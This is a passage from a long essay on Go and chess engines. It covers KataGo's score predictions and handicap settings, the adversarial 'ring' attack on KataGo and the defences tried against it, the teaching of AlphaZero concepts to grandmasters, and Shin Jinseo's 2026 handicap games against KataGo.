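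The paper does show that a program can value the score and still be very strong, so any loss of strength from doing so must be small enough to allow that. With 1,600 playouts per move on each side, KataGo won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo, Facebook's version of AlphaZero, which maximises only its chance of winning. But KataGo differed from ELF in many other ways, so the result doesn't show how the score utility affected its strength.

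Wu writes that valuing the score also helps in training. Unlike AlphaZero, KataGo plays its training games to the end, because points still count and the policy can learn even from hopeless positions. To save time, it searches less once a side's win probability has been below 5 per cent for five turns, and it uses fewer of those positions for training.

### Predicting the score and playing for it

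Besides maximising the score utility, KataGo's network learns to *predict* the final score and the owner of every point on the board. People often confuse these two features and credit the score utility with KataGo's rapid learning. A program could make the same predictions and still play only to win, in which case it might estimate its lead at 8.5 points and then give away eight of them.

The predictions help because a win or a loss carries little information. Suppose a program loses a training game after misjudging one corner. The result alone doesn't show which part of the network's evaluation was wrong. If the network also predicted who would own each point, its errors would all be in that corner, and training could correct the evaluation there directly. Earlier researchers had tried similar predictions in a program called CGI, which learned from existing games, and found that they made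 it slightly stronger.

Wu tested the value of the score and ownership predictions by training KataGo for about two days with and without them. The full version reached 1329 Elo and the version without them reached 1139, a gap of 190 Elo, at which the stronger side should win about three games in four. The version without the predictions needed about 1.65 times as much training to reach the same level.

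This 190 Elo gap comes from removing the predictions, so it doesn't show how much the score utility helps or hurts. The two effects are hard to separate completely, however, because KataGo computes the score utility from the score prediction. Wu does not describe what the version without predictions used in place of the score prediction, and some of the gap may reflect a changed objective rather than slower learning.

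### Assuming a weaker opponent

Handicap games are difficult for a program that has learned by playing itself. If White starts 40 points behind against an equal opponent, nearly every move has a win probability close to zero. A score utility still lets the program rank these moves, but it does not teach the program how to come from behind. A strong human giving handicap stones waits for the weaker player's mistakes and catches up gradually, but a program that assumes perfect replies does not allow for such mistakes.

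In Wu's training run for KataGo, 5 per cent of games gave Black extra moves at the start, up to three on a full board. In nine out of ten of these games, the system then adjusted komi until the network estimated that the game was fair. This familiarises the network with positions that have many extra stones, but doesn't teach it what to do when hopelessly behind.

The settings file describes a more direct approach, in which KataGo can adjust its estimates as if it were stronger or weaker than its opponent. The setting, called the "playout doubling advantage", runs from −3 to 3. The name suggests that each unit stands for a doubling of one side's search, so at 3 KataGo would evaluate positions as if it searched eight times as much as its opponent.

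By default, KataGo works out this value from the handicap or an unusual komi. If it is giving stones, it assumes it is the stronger player. Its win probability rises well above zero, and moves that leave a weaker player chances to make mistakes become more valuable than moves that settle the game at a loss. If KataGo is receiving stones, it assumes its opponent is stronger, and moves that protect its lead become more valuable. According to the settings file, this greatly improves KataGo's handicap play, but the file gives no figures.

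Like dynamic komi, KataGo's setting moves win probabilities away from zero and one, where the search has trouble telling moves apart. Dynamic komi does this by giving the program a false value for the score needed to win. KataGo's setting instead changes the program's assumption about its opponent, and in a handicap game the new assumption is usually true. The handicap provides a little of the information about the opponent that AlphaGo lacked.

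The default adjustment affects only the moves KataGo plays. If a user asks it to analyse a handicap game, it still calculates its estimates as if the two players were equal. Setting the advantage by hand changes the analysis too, so the win probability and predicted score for the same position can vary with that setting.

### A counterpart in chess

A chess game has no margin of victory, but programs trained only on results can waste time the way AlphaGo wasted points. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, became known for aimless play in won endings. A checkmate in 10 moves and one in 60 have the same value to such a program, so it might shuffle pieces or pass up an obvious mate while staying completely winning. The main limit on this is the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. As that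 limit approaches, some moves no longer lead to a win, so the search favours moves that make progress.

To fix this, the developers had the network also predict how many moves remain in the game. Once the result looks fairly clear, the search slightly prefers shorter wins and longer defeats. This is close to the tie-breaking rule from the mailing list, since the number of moves matters mainly when the candidate moves have similar winning chances. KataGo's score utility, by contrast, applies throughout the game and can outweigh a real difference in winning chances. The chess remedy should therefore weaken play less, but it is also less important, because a quick mate is a convenience, while a ten-point lead in Go protects against mistakes.

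### What a score reading changes for a student

KataGo's most useful feature for someone reviewing a game may be that it reports an expected score. Suppose a player makes a five-point mistake in the quiet endgame of the bell-curve model. If the player was 2.5 points ahead, they are now 2.5 behind, and their win probability drops from 80 to 20 per cent. If they were 20 points ahead, they are still 15 ahead, and their win probability hardly changes. A student who looks only at win probability will notice the mistake in the first game and miss it in the second, though the lesson is the same. Amateurs often win by so much that the win probability can stay near 0 or 100 per cent for half the game.

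The ownership prediction also shows where the points are. If a student counted a corner as secure territory and KataGo predicts that the opponent will own most of it, the student at least knows which part of the board to study. Such a prediction would have helped the commentators on Lee's games, who had trouble counting the centre as White's before any stones enclosed it.

A score estimate also helps to explain puzzling moves. If a move lowers the expected score but raises the win probability, the program is giving up points for a safer win. If a move looks bad to the student but is better on both measures, either the student doesn't understand why it is good or the network is wrong. The student cannot tell which from KataGo's numbers, because they all come from the same network.

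Showing the score to a tenth of a point makes this limitation easy to forget. Nordic Go Dojo's *Table*, a list of handicap settings and their value in points, relies on KataGo for its estimates. A reader commented that, by Wu's own account, these become less reliable in very lopsided positions, such as games with many handicap stones. Another commenter, antti, asked whether playing the position out would be a fair check, since two copies of a program might share the same error. It wouldn't be, because if KataGo evaluates a dead group as alive, its ownership map, score and win probability will all reflect that mistake. Amateurs later learned to beat KataGo by inducing this kind of misjudgement.

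Even an accurate score estimate can be misread. The reader on Nordic Go Dojo described it as the change in komi that would make the game even, which is what α means in SAI. In Wu's paper, KataGo's prediction is an average of possible final margins, and the two numbers can differ widely. Suppose Black has a 60 per cent chance of winning a fight and the game by 20.5 points, and a 40 per cent chance of losing by 40.5. Black's average margin is −3.9 points, but a student would be wrong to read this as "slightly behind", because Black is more likely to win and White would need about 20 extra points of komi to have an even chance.

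The score also depends on both sides continuing to play at KataGo's level. A three-point lead may rest on an unlikely move 20 turns later, and a student who will never find that move doesn't have the lead in practice. The student can look at KataGo's predicted sequence, try other moves and watch the numbers change. This is a good way to discover which moves lose points, but the student still has to work out why, perhaps with a teacher who may be no better placed to explain it. When KataGo rates one arrangement of stones 1.5 points above another, a professional can often explain the choice afterwards, but nothing in KataGo's output confirms that the explanation is right.

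## A pattern that KataGo misses and amateurs can see

AlphaGo lost its fourth game to Lee after misjudging a single fight, but nobody could produce such a fight on demand. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023), first published in 2022, showed how to do this to KataGo. The researchers trained a second program solely to beat it. The second program won about 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, which was set to play well above the level of the best humans, even though the second program loses to beginners.

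### How the attacking program learned

KataGo learned by playing against itself. The attacker instead played against a frozen copy of KataGo and trained only on its own turns, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. The attacker's network started out random and would have lost every game to a strong opponent, so the researchers began with an early, weak version of KataGo. They moved on to stronger versions as the attacker's win rate rose, and then let KataGo search more and more.

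The researchers could run any position through KataGo's network and read the output, but they did not use the numbers inside the network. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has this much access. The attacker used the output in its tree search. A normal search chooses the opponent's moves the way the program would choose its own, but the attacker's search took them from KataGo's policy. A move that most players would refute could therefore still look good if KataGo's policy failed to refute it. AlphaGo's failed threats in game 4 also depended on bad replies, but here KataGo's policy provided evidence that the opponent would make them.

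The first attack worked only when KataGo played with little or no search. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker's scattered stones still stood in KataGo's territory. Under the computer rules in use, the territory around those stones did not count. After its last move, KataGo predicted a win by 135 points on average, but it lost by 86. These losses are weak evidence about KataGo's judgement of Go, because human players would have agreed to remove the stones before counting. The researchers blocked the trick by restricting when KataGo could pass, and trained a new attacker.

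The second attack wins under anyone's rules. Its training took about 14 per cent of the computing that KataGo's had taken. The table shows its results against KataGo without the passing restriction. The attacker used 600 playouts per move throughout. (The researchers count "visits", which are nearly the same as playouts.)

| KataGo's playouts per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
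| None, policy only | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The last two figures are rough, because 50 games is a small sample. But even with 10 million playouts per move, which take more than an hour on a good home computer, KataGo lost most of its games.

The attacker is nevertheless a poor Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points with Black and by 65.5 with White. It also played more than 2,300 games on a public server, KGS, which ranked it at about 17 kyu, a beginner's grade. Its search still modelled its human opponents as KataGo, which may have hurt its play a little, but the results show that it does not beat KataGo by being better at Go.

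### A ring of stones

The attacker places a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that connect into a closed ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside. If the attacker fills the ring's last liberty, it captures the whole ring and the small group inside survives.

If the ring has 40 stones, the attacker gains 40 points on the board and KataGo loses 40, which changes the margin by 80. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, lists six sample games that the attacker won against KataGo without search, by margins of 106.5 to 137.5 points. Losing the ring is disastrous whether a program is built to maximise wins, points or both, so KataGo's objective cannot explain the mistake.

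Wang and colleagues describe one game in detail, in which KataGo played Black with 1,600 playouts per move. The attacker opened badly. At move 20 it began to build the small group, and from move 74 it slowly surrounded the ring. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move and won by a huge margin. The team's Go expert thought that someone who had played for only a few months might have found that move. KataGo played elsewhere, and after move 189 nothing could save the ring.

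Wu has suggested that KataGo misjudges ring-shaped groups because its network is convolutional. Each layer combines information from neighbouring points, so information about a liberty spreads along a group step by step. In a ring, it can go all the way round and return to where it started. If the network does not register that it has already counted a liberty, it may count it again and rate the ring as very safe.

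Wang and colleagues tested whether the ring shape matters. In one position, they broke the ring by swapping the colour of a single stone. This did not change which groups would live or what the best moves were, and it changed the score by at most a point. Many versions of KataGo nevertheless evaluated the two positions very differently. This is good evidence that the shape triggers the error, though it does not show that repeated counting is the reason.

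### What KataGo's estimate showed

In the detailed game, KataGo's estimated win probability passed 90 per cent before move 10. That was reasonable, because a strong human would also have had a large advantage by then. In the attacker's games, the estimate typically stays above 99 per cent for most of the game and then collapses, often one move before the capture. The ring may have been beyond saving for many moves by then.

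KataGo's win-probability estimate does not always collapse all at once. In one randomly chosen game, it swung wildly between moves 248 and 272, during a ko fight, before settling on a loss. Those swings would have given a user some warning, but late in the game. The attacker's estimates changed more slowly and were less extreme.

More search helps somewhat. The team's expert picked ten lost games and found the last position in each from which KataGo could still have won. With 1,600 playouts, KataGo chose a losing move in all ten, and with 500,000 it chose a winning move in eight. But in five positions from games it had lost with a million playouts per move, KataGo did not find a winning move even with a billion. The horizon effect may partly explain this, since the network may rate the doomed ring as safe in any line that stops before the capture. The attacker also seems to have learned to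 set longer traps. In its wins against KataGo with 10 million playouts, the capture came about eight moves after KataGo's last chance to win, compared with six in the games with less search.

A general check of KataGo's accuracy would probably miss the problem. Spight proposed testing win probabilities against the results of professional games. Suppose such a test covered a million positions rated at 99 per cent, ten of which contained a doomed ring. If the favoured side won 99 per cent of the ordinary games but only 3 per cent of the games with rings, its overall win rate would be 98.999 per cent. The estimates would look almost perfectly accurate despite being badly wrong in those ten positions.

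### Pelrine's games

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team, which was then the strongest program available on KGS. He also beat it after giving it three, five and nine handicap stones. Nine stones are worth well over 100 points, and a professional who received them would almost never lose to anyone.

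He also beat KataGo when it used 100,000 playouts per move. He had placed the inner group by move 36 and surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210. The hard parts are surrounding the ring before KataGo defends it and keeping enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

Of the three explanations for a puzzling move, this one most clearly involves a mistake. Someone who says "your ring is in danger" can prove it by playing out the capture. They do not need to judge the whole board as well as KataGo does, an ability the experts lacked when they assessed move 37. The claim that people cannot spot a superior player's errors is therefore too broad. An amateur who deferred to KataGo's 99 per cent win estimate would have dropped a correct objection.

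Checking with another program might not have helped, because several programs share the flaw and can all wrongly rate a ring as safe. The attacker, which had trained only against KataGo, won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. People using the same method beat both, as well as SAI and FineArt, which is made by the Chinese company Tencent.

But people learned of this weakness from a program trained to beat KataGo, not from watching KataGo play. Professionals and amateurs had studied with KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before. Amateurs can see the danger once the ring is on the board, but they had not known that the ring was worth building.

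### The defences

From December 2022, Wu started 0.08 per cent of KataGo's training games from hand-picked positions in which the attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 400 games against a new KataGo network that used search. The researchers then trained the attacker further, and it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 playouts and 17.5 per cent at 100,000. It still captured rings, but in a slightly different way.

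Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first was Wu's, which by then used more positions. In the second, KataGo trained against the latest attacker and the attacker then trained against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. For the third, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, a design from image recognition in which distant parts of the board can exchange information directly. This tested Wu's explanation, because information no longer had to travel round the ring step by step.

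| Defence | Attacks made before the defence | Attacks trained against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training (December 2023 network) | 0% | 65% at 4,096 playouts, 27% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent | 42% at 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 playouts | 78% at 65,536 |

The percentages are the attackers' win rates. They can't be used to rank the defences, because the attackers trained for different lengths of time. But all three defences held up well against old attacks and failed against new ones. After the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues also trained a new attacker, using less than 5 per cent of the computing that had gone into the defended program. It won 81 per cent of games when KataGo used 512 playouts, but only 4 per cent when KataGo used 4,096. So the arms race made KataGo harder to beat when it searched more.

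The successive rings looked only slightly different to a human and were about equally easy to defend against. A beginner would learn from the first example to check whether the ring can escape, but KataGo's training evidently did not produce that general rule.

Tseng and colleagues also beat the December 2023 network with an attack that does not use a ring. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, apparently to capture one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. This "gift" attack won 91 per cent of games at 512 playouts but was weaker against deeper search. Pelrine beat the same network by hand in March 2024, when it was using a single playout per move.

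Since the transformer also failed, Tseng and colleagues suspect that training by self-play is the cause. A program that plays only copies of itself may never have to learn how rings die. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) instead trained two networks on human games and tested them on 24 of the original attacker's games. A purely convolutional network had an "attack probability" of 70 per cent, and one that mixed convolutional and transformer layers had 24 per cent. The first network was vulnerable without any self-play, so self-play cannot be the whole cause. Rings are rare in human games too, which may be what the two kinds of training have in common. The mixed design looks promising, but Ju and colleagues tested it only on existing games, and earlier defences had also done well against existing attacks.

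No published test seems to cover KataGo's networks from 2025 or 2026. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. Wu had by then added positions from their latest attacks to its training, but a new attacker still won 56 per cent of games against it at 65,536 playouts. In his 2026 interview with Lantz, Morse says that KataGo's community still collects positions that the program misreads and trains it on them. Current networks have therefore probably seen many more rings and should resist the known attacks. No one knows whether they would resist a new one, and the record since 2022 gives little reason to assume that they would.

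### Whether contrived positions matter

An obvious reply is that these positions are contrived. Wu says that rings are very uncommon in normal play, and no serious player would choose the attacker's opening moves. Someone who uses KataGo to review ordinary games can accept this reply. If a misjudged ring decided one ordinary game in 10,000, a student who reviewed 1,000 games would have about a 10 per cent chance of meeting one, and KataGo's other mistakes would matter more.

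The reply is much weaker when an opponent chooses the positions. Pelrine could produce a ring in game after game, so the rarity of rings in ordinary play did not protect KataGo. He also did not need the computing power or the access to KataGo that the attacking program had used, because he could learn the method from game records.

In the ring games, KataGo chose all its own moves. It built the ring, left it undefended and had many turns in which to save it. The word "contrived" is also misleading, then, because it suggests that someone set up the board unfairly. Wang and colleagues contrast their attack with work from about the same time by Lan and colleagues, who made KataGo play badly by adding two stones to the board, as if KataGo had just chosen a poor move.

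KataGo may also miss the pattern partly because it is rare. Self-play corrects mistakes that lose games, so the remaining mistakes tend to be in positions that self-play seldom reaches. A good record in ordinary games is therefore weak evidence about unusual ones, and an opponent can sometimes reach such positions without having studied the program. Lee, for example, had no attacking program to learn from when he played the wedge in game 4.

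## Teaching people what the engines know

Pelrine could see a danger that KataGo failed to detect. More often, the engine (a program that plays or analyses a game) chooses a good move that an expert would reject. Such moves can become familiar. The corner sequence that Go professionals have favoured most since 2017 had almost never appeared in their games before then. It is harder to establish whether players now understand these moves or have only learned to copy them.

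The most direct test comes from chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted ideas from AlphaZero's network and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players. Most of the team worked at Google DeepMind. Their main example of knowledge that only a machine has is move 37, although by Wu's account that was one of several good moves.

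### A concept as a direction in the network

A neural network processes a position in layers, each of which turns the position into a long list of numbers, *z*. The list has 16,384 entries in the layer that Schut and colleagues studied most. The researchers represent a concept as a list of weights, *v*, of the same length. Multiplying each number in *z* by its weight and adding the results gives a score, *v*·*z*, for how strongly the concept is present. Geometrically, *v* is a direction, and the score measures how far the network's activity points in that direction.

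Nobody told the method which ideas to look for. It compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with a line that the search had examined and rated clearly worse. If AlphaZero preferred the first line because it increased some concept, that concept should score higher at every step of it. The method therefore looks for the simplest *v* that meets this condition:

$$\min \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+}\ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^{-}\quad\text{for every } t\le T$$

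Here *z*<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> is the network's activity *t* moves into the preferred line, *z*<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup> is its activity at the same depth in the worse line, and *T* is 5 or 10. The calculation minimises the total size of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero. Setting every weight to zero would satisfy the condition as printed, so the actual calculation presumably also requires a minimum gap. If the preferred line is good because it prevents something, the inequality is reversed.

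Suppose the lists had only three numbers, (4, 2, 1) in the preferred line and (1, 2, 3) in the worse one. The weights (1, 0, 0) give scores of 4 and 1, so they separate the two lines using only the first number. One pair proves little, because many other weights would also separate the lines. Schut and colleagues therefore compared each preferred line with several worse ones that branched off at different moves.

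Most of the resulting vectors were useless or already familiar, so the team filtered them. They began with positions where the final AlphaZero disagreed with a slightly weaker version from earlier in training, which favours ideas that AlphaZero learned late. Then they tested whether each concept could be taught to a much earlier version, which chose the final version's move in fewer than 20 per cent of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained this earlier version on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. Training on a useful concept should improve its results more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

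The novelty filter compared how well *v* could be rebuilt from patterns of network activity in AlphaZero's own games and in grandmasters' games. A concept passed only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match. Another 27.1 per cent failed, and about 17 out of 1,000 candidates would survive both filters.

"Novel" here means only that the filter has detected a pattern less typical of the games people have played. A grandmaster may know such an idea well but seldom get the chance to use it.

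### Four grandmasters

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, names the players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. All four have held world championship titles of some kind. They worked at home and received no names or descriptions for the concepts. In the first phase, each had two hours to choose moves in 12 or 16 positions, four for each concept. In the second, they spent an hour studying the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred moves and main continuations. In the third, they had two hours for new positions illustrating the same concepts.

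An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's written comments gave faulty reasoning for it. The scores were published without the players' names.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
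| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | +22 |

(The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would be right for 7 out of 16.)

All four players improved, but the fourth solved only one more puzzle than before. The first player's zero was probably partly bad luck, so some improvement was likely even without a lesson. Across the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for a total gain of 11 puzzles, or 0.85 per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which would make the gain highly significant, but that figure is too small. Given their own counts of rises, ties and falls and the total gain, the standard error must be at least 0.3. The average gain is then less than three standard errors from zero, which is still reasonable evidence that the scores really improved.

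The reason the grandmasters improved is less certain. The test on student networks had a control, in which networks trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but the test on grandmasters had none. After an hour with AlphaZero's analysis, a player might only have learned to distrust the obvious move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but think it less likely with elite players, who already look for unobvious ideas. A second group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero positions for an hour would have helped to test this explanation, but there are few grandmasters to recruit. The team call their result a proof of concept, which seems right.

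### The bishop on g5

In one position from the first phase, White had a bishop to bring into play on move 9. The grandmaster put it on the square e3, following the usual advice to develop pieces and control the centre. AlphaZero put it on g5, where Black can attack it by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3, which it could have reached in one move.

White loses no time with the detour, because Black has also spent a move. The position is the same as after the grandmaster's choice, with Black to play, except that Black's pawn is on h6.

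That pawn makes a much stranger idea possible. In one of AlphaZero's continuations, White's queen captures a pawn in the centre, and Black moves a knight so that a bishop attacks the queen. White takes the knight, lets the bishop take the queen, and then recaptures the bishop. By the usual values, White has given up a queen worth 9 points for a knight, a bishop and a pawn worth 7 in total. Chess players are taught to avoid such trades, and White gets no immediate attack in return and simply carries on developing. Yet White is better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed, whereas White would be lost if the pawn were still on h7.

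After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever" and explained that a pawn on h6 makes advancing the f-pawn less attractive for Black and gives White's pawns something to attack. In the published comment, the grandmaster does not mention the queen sacrifice, which Schut and colleagues consider the potentially new part. Both explanations may be correct, but they came from people, as AlphaZero supplied only moves and evaluations.

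Another position for the same concept has White preparing to push a pawn away from its own king, which the grandmaster described as "not natural". Schut and colleagues admit that what the two positions have in common is perhaps not immediately clear. They describe the concept roughly as using the opponent's weaknesses to improve one's pieces and restrain the other side, which could also describe much of good chess. Still, the grandmaster who studied it improved from a score of zero out of four to two out of four. Evidently, people can learn from examples something that nobody can state precisely, which is also how most players acquire their feel for a position.

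Other lessons failed. One concept was to take space instead of winning back a lost pawn. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one such position before the lesson, but after it rejected the corresponding move in a new position because Black could apparently keep the extra material. On the final test, players also often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another. Schut and colleagues suggest that players may have followed old habits even when they had learned the idea.

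### Professional Go before and after AlphaGo

Go professionals have had years to learn from engines, and their games provide far more data. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves from the first 60 moves of professional games played between 1950 and 2021. For every move, they had KataGo simulate 10,000 continuations and compared the win probability after the human's move with that after KataGo's own choice. A move received a higher quality score if it lost less win probability relative to KataGo's choice.

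The quality of play had changed little in 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. To measure novelty, the team found the first move in each game that produced a sequence never seen earlier in their data, and subtracted its number from 60. A game whose first new sequence came at move 10 scores 50. This score should fall gradually as old games accumulate, and it did until AlphaGo, after which it jumped.

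The sizes come from a regression that controls for the player and the move number. In the table, zero is the quality of ordinary moves before AlphaGo.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The move that first made the game new | −0.61 | +0.50 | +1.11 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 | +0.60 |

The units appear to be percentage points of win probability. A player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so an average gain of 0.6 per move adds up to about 18 percentage points by move 60.

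The title's claim about novelty is weaker. New moves improved more than others, but they remained slightly worse than other moves even after 2016. Each game also has only one new move, which accounts for about 3 per cent of the total improvement if all 60 moves count equally. Novelty could have helped more by leading to positions that players then handled better, but this regression doesn't test that.

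A before-and-after comparison cannot by itself show that engines caused the change. *Computers and chess masters*, a study of elite chess players' moves, cites better evidence from a natural experiment with Go players in South Korea. Players serving in the army, who had no access to the new engines, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The paper also cites research in which the quality of Go moves began to rise after a free engine appeared in early 2017 and levelled off about two percentage points higher within two years. Younger players gained considerably more.

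All these measurements use an engine to evaluate play, so a professional who adopts KataGo's preferred moves scores higher even where KataGo is wrong. KataGo is so much stronger than people that most of the measured gain is probably real, but the method cannot detect errors that players have learned from the engine.

### Copying and understanding

Fanatical Futurist's *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike* (2026) describes professionals training to copy engine moves as closely as they can, even when they don't understand the reasons for them. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that agreement between human moves and those of a program like AlphaGo Zero has risen steeply since 2017. But agreement is a poor test of copying, because a player who understood the game better would also choose the engine's move more often.

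Shin and colleagues looked for improvement in moves where memory should not help. The human moves that differed from KataGo's choice, about 60 per cent of those in their data, improved. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99 per cent of openings are new by move 21. Replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's line improved as well.

These results rule out the memorisation of whole openings, but not subtler kinds of memorisation. A move that differs from KataGo's first choice may be its second choice, or the first choice of an older engine that the player studied. A whole-board position can also be new even when each corner contains a sequence that both players have memorised.

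Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, studied those corners in nearly 70,000 professional games played between 2003 and 2021, using the first eight alternating moves in each quarter of the board. Before engines, the four most popular patterns made up 8 to 13 per cent of the total. Afterwards their share reached 37 per cent. A standard index of concentration, the sum of the squared shares, rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, which is equivalent to going from 200 equally common patterns to 20.

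So professionals were leaving known games earlier while choosing from far fewer corner patterns. These findings are compatible because players can arrange a small set of patterns in many ways. That also fits what the Go teacher Morse told Lantz. He said the real lesson was that a player can break off any pattern at any point if something elsewhere on the board matters more, although people had expected players simply to copy the engines' patterns. To decide when to break off, a player has to judge the whole board and cannot rely on a memorised corner sequence.

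The strongest players converged most on the same patterns. In 2021, ten patterns made up 66.8 per cent of those played by the top tenth of professionals, compared with 52.6 per cent for the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues argue that because an engine "does not explain", learning from it requires knowledge that top players already have. That is plausible, but top players may also spend more time memorising. The researchers found that professionals now spend less time on the standard patterns and more on the later game, beyond what they have prepared. People who have memorised the openings would probably do this whether or not they understand them.

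Even Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, who studies KataGo's suggestions every day, matches the engine's move only 37.5 per cent of the time, according to figures from the Korean league cited in Live in the Future. The average for professionals is 28.5 per cent. These figures show how much of a game a player still has to decide without a remembered answer, but they don't measure error, because a different move may be just as good.

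Professionals have probably memorised the corner sequences, and their improvement in unfamiliar positions suggests that their judgement has got better too. None of these studies tests whether they can also explain the reasons for the moves.

### What a lesson cannot settle

Teaching works best for types of move that recur. Professionals who have seen hundreds of engine games are much less surprised by the engines' play, and they no longer take a familiar type of move for a mistake, as the commentators did in 2016.

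This teaching helps less with a single unfamiliar choice. After their lesson, the four grandmasters still failed to give AlphaZero's answer with acceptable reasoning in 27 of 51 positions. They could assume that AlphaZero was right, because the researchers had removed positions where its evaluation disagreed with the results of further self-play or changed abruptly along the line. Someone watching an engine for errors would need to recognise exactly the positions that were removed. A player who has learned to trust strange moves might even be worse at spotting those positions.

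A lesson can also teach a choice that makes sense only for the engine. In one drawn endgame from the study, AlphaZero pushed a pawn and forced an immediate draw. The grandmaster said that many moves kept the draw and that this was the worst of them in practice, because it gave the opponent no chance to go wrong. AlphaZero assigns the same value to every drawing move, much as AlphaGo did with its slack moves, and it assumes an opponent as strong as itself. The grandmaster fully understood the move and was right not to want to play it, but the study's scoring rule would have marked any other drawing move as wrong.

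## Shin Jinseo against KataGo in 2026

In July 2026, Shin Jinseo, who studies KataGo's suggestions every day, played three games against the program in Seoul. He received a two-stone handicap in each game, lost the first and won the other two. The games show how a strong human protects a lead against a better player, and how KataGo plays when it is behind, which few opponents see.

### The terms

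The Korea Baduk Association arranged the games for the tenth anniversary of AlphaGo's match with Lee. According to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘이세돌·알파고 10년’…신진서, 바둑 AI ‘카타고’와 빅매치*, Shin had five hours per game, followed by one 30-second overtime period, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) adds that KataGo had to stop calculating during Shin's turns. KataGo therefore had at most about 48 minutes to calculate in game 2, which lasted four hours and 50 minutes.

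The Go server Tygem ran KataGo on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, according to Asia Today's *신진서, 현존 최강 AI ‘카타고’에 승리…“절단 수가 승착*. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that KataGo could consider 26,000 variations in 20 seconds. If each variation was one playout, KataGo searched about 16 times as much per move as when it beat ELF OpenGo.

Two black stones at the start and a komi of only half a point for White gave Shin a lead of about 18.5 points. According to Son, a reporter who covered the match, Shin chose two stones himself because he thought that humans could not win an even game and that three stones would make him the favourite. Park reports in *인류 최강 신진서, '2점 접바둑'으로 '최강 AI' 이길까* that Shin had never beaten a Go program with two stones before the organisers approached him. Nate Morse said in the interview with Lantz that the Chinese program FineArt wins roughly 90 per cent of its two-stone games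 against professionals, though those are casual games at a minute a move.

The broadcasts gave Shin a 99 per cent chance of winning at the start of each game. That figure makes sense only if the players are equally strong. A professional who takes two stones against FineArt starts with about the same lead as Shin had, and loses nine games out of ten. Shin was more realistic, and put his chances below 10 per cent if he fought in the middle game and at 60 to 70 per cent or more if he could keep the game calm until the endgame.

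### Whether the handicap setting was on

Neither the organisers nor Wu seems to have said publicly whether Tygem used KataGo's handicap setting, which makes the program play as if its opponent were weaker. Morse told Lantz that some of KataGo's handicap features "were tuned down a little bit" and that the sponsors might turn the handicap mode on for a rematch. His account is second-hand, and he had at first believed the mode was on because KataGo's opening in game 1 looked strange.

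The setting is on by default except in analysis. If Morse is right, then Tygem must have either switched it off or taken KataGo's moves from an analysis. This is an inference, and the setting is probably still the largest unknown in the match.

### Game 1: a move that lost a point

White moves first in a handicap game. With its second stone, KataGo approached Shin's upper-right corner from three spaces away, though a human would normally play closer. Hong Min-pyo, the national team coach, said while commentating on television that he had never seen such a move in his life, according to Segye Ilbo's *[속보] 신진서, 인공지능과 접바둑서 흑 불계패…2점 깔고도 역전 허용*.

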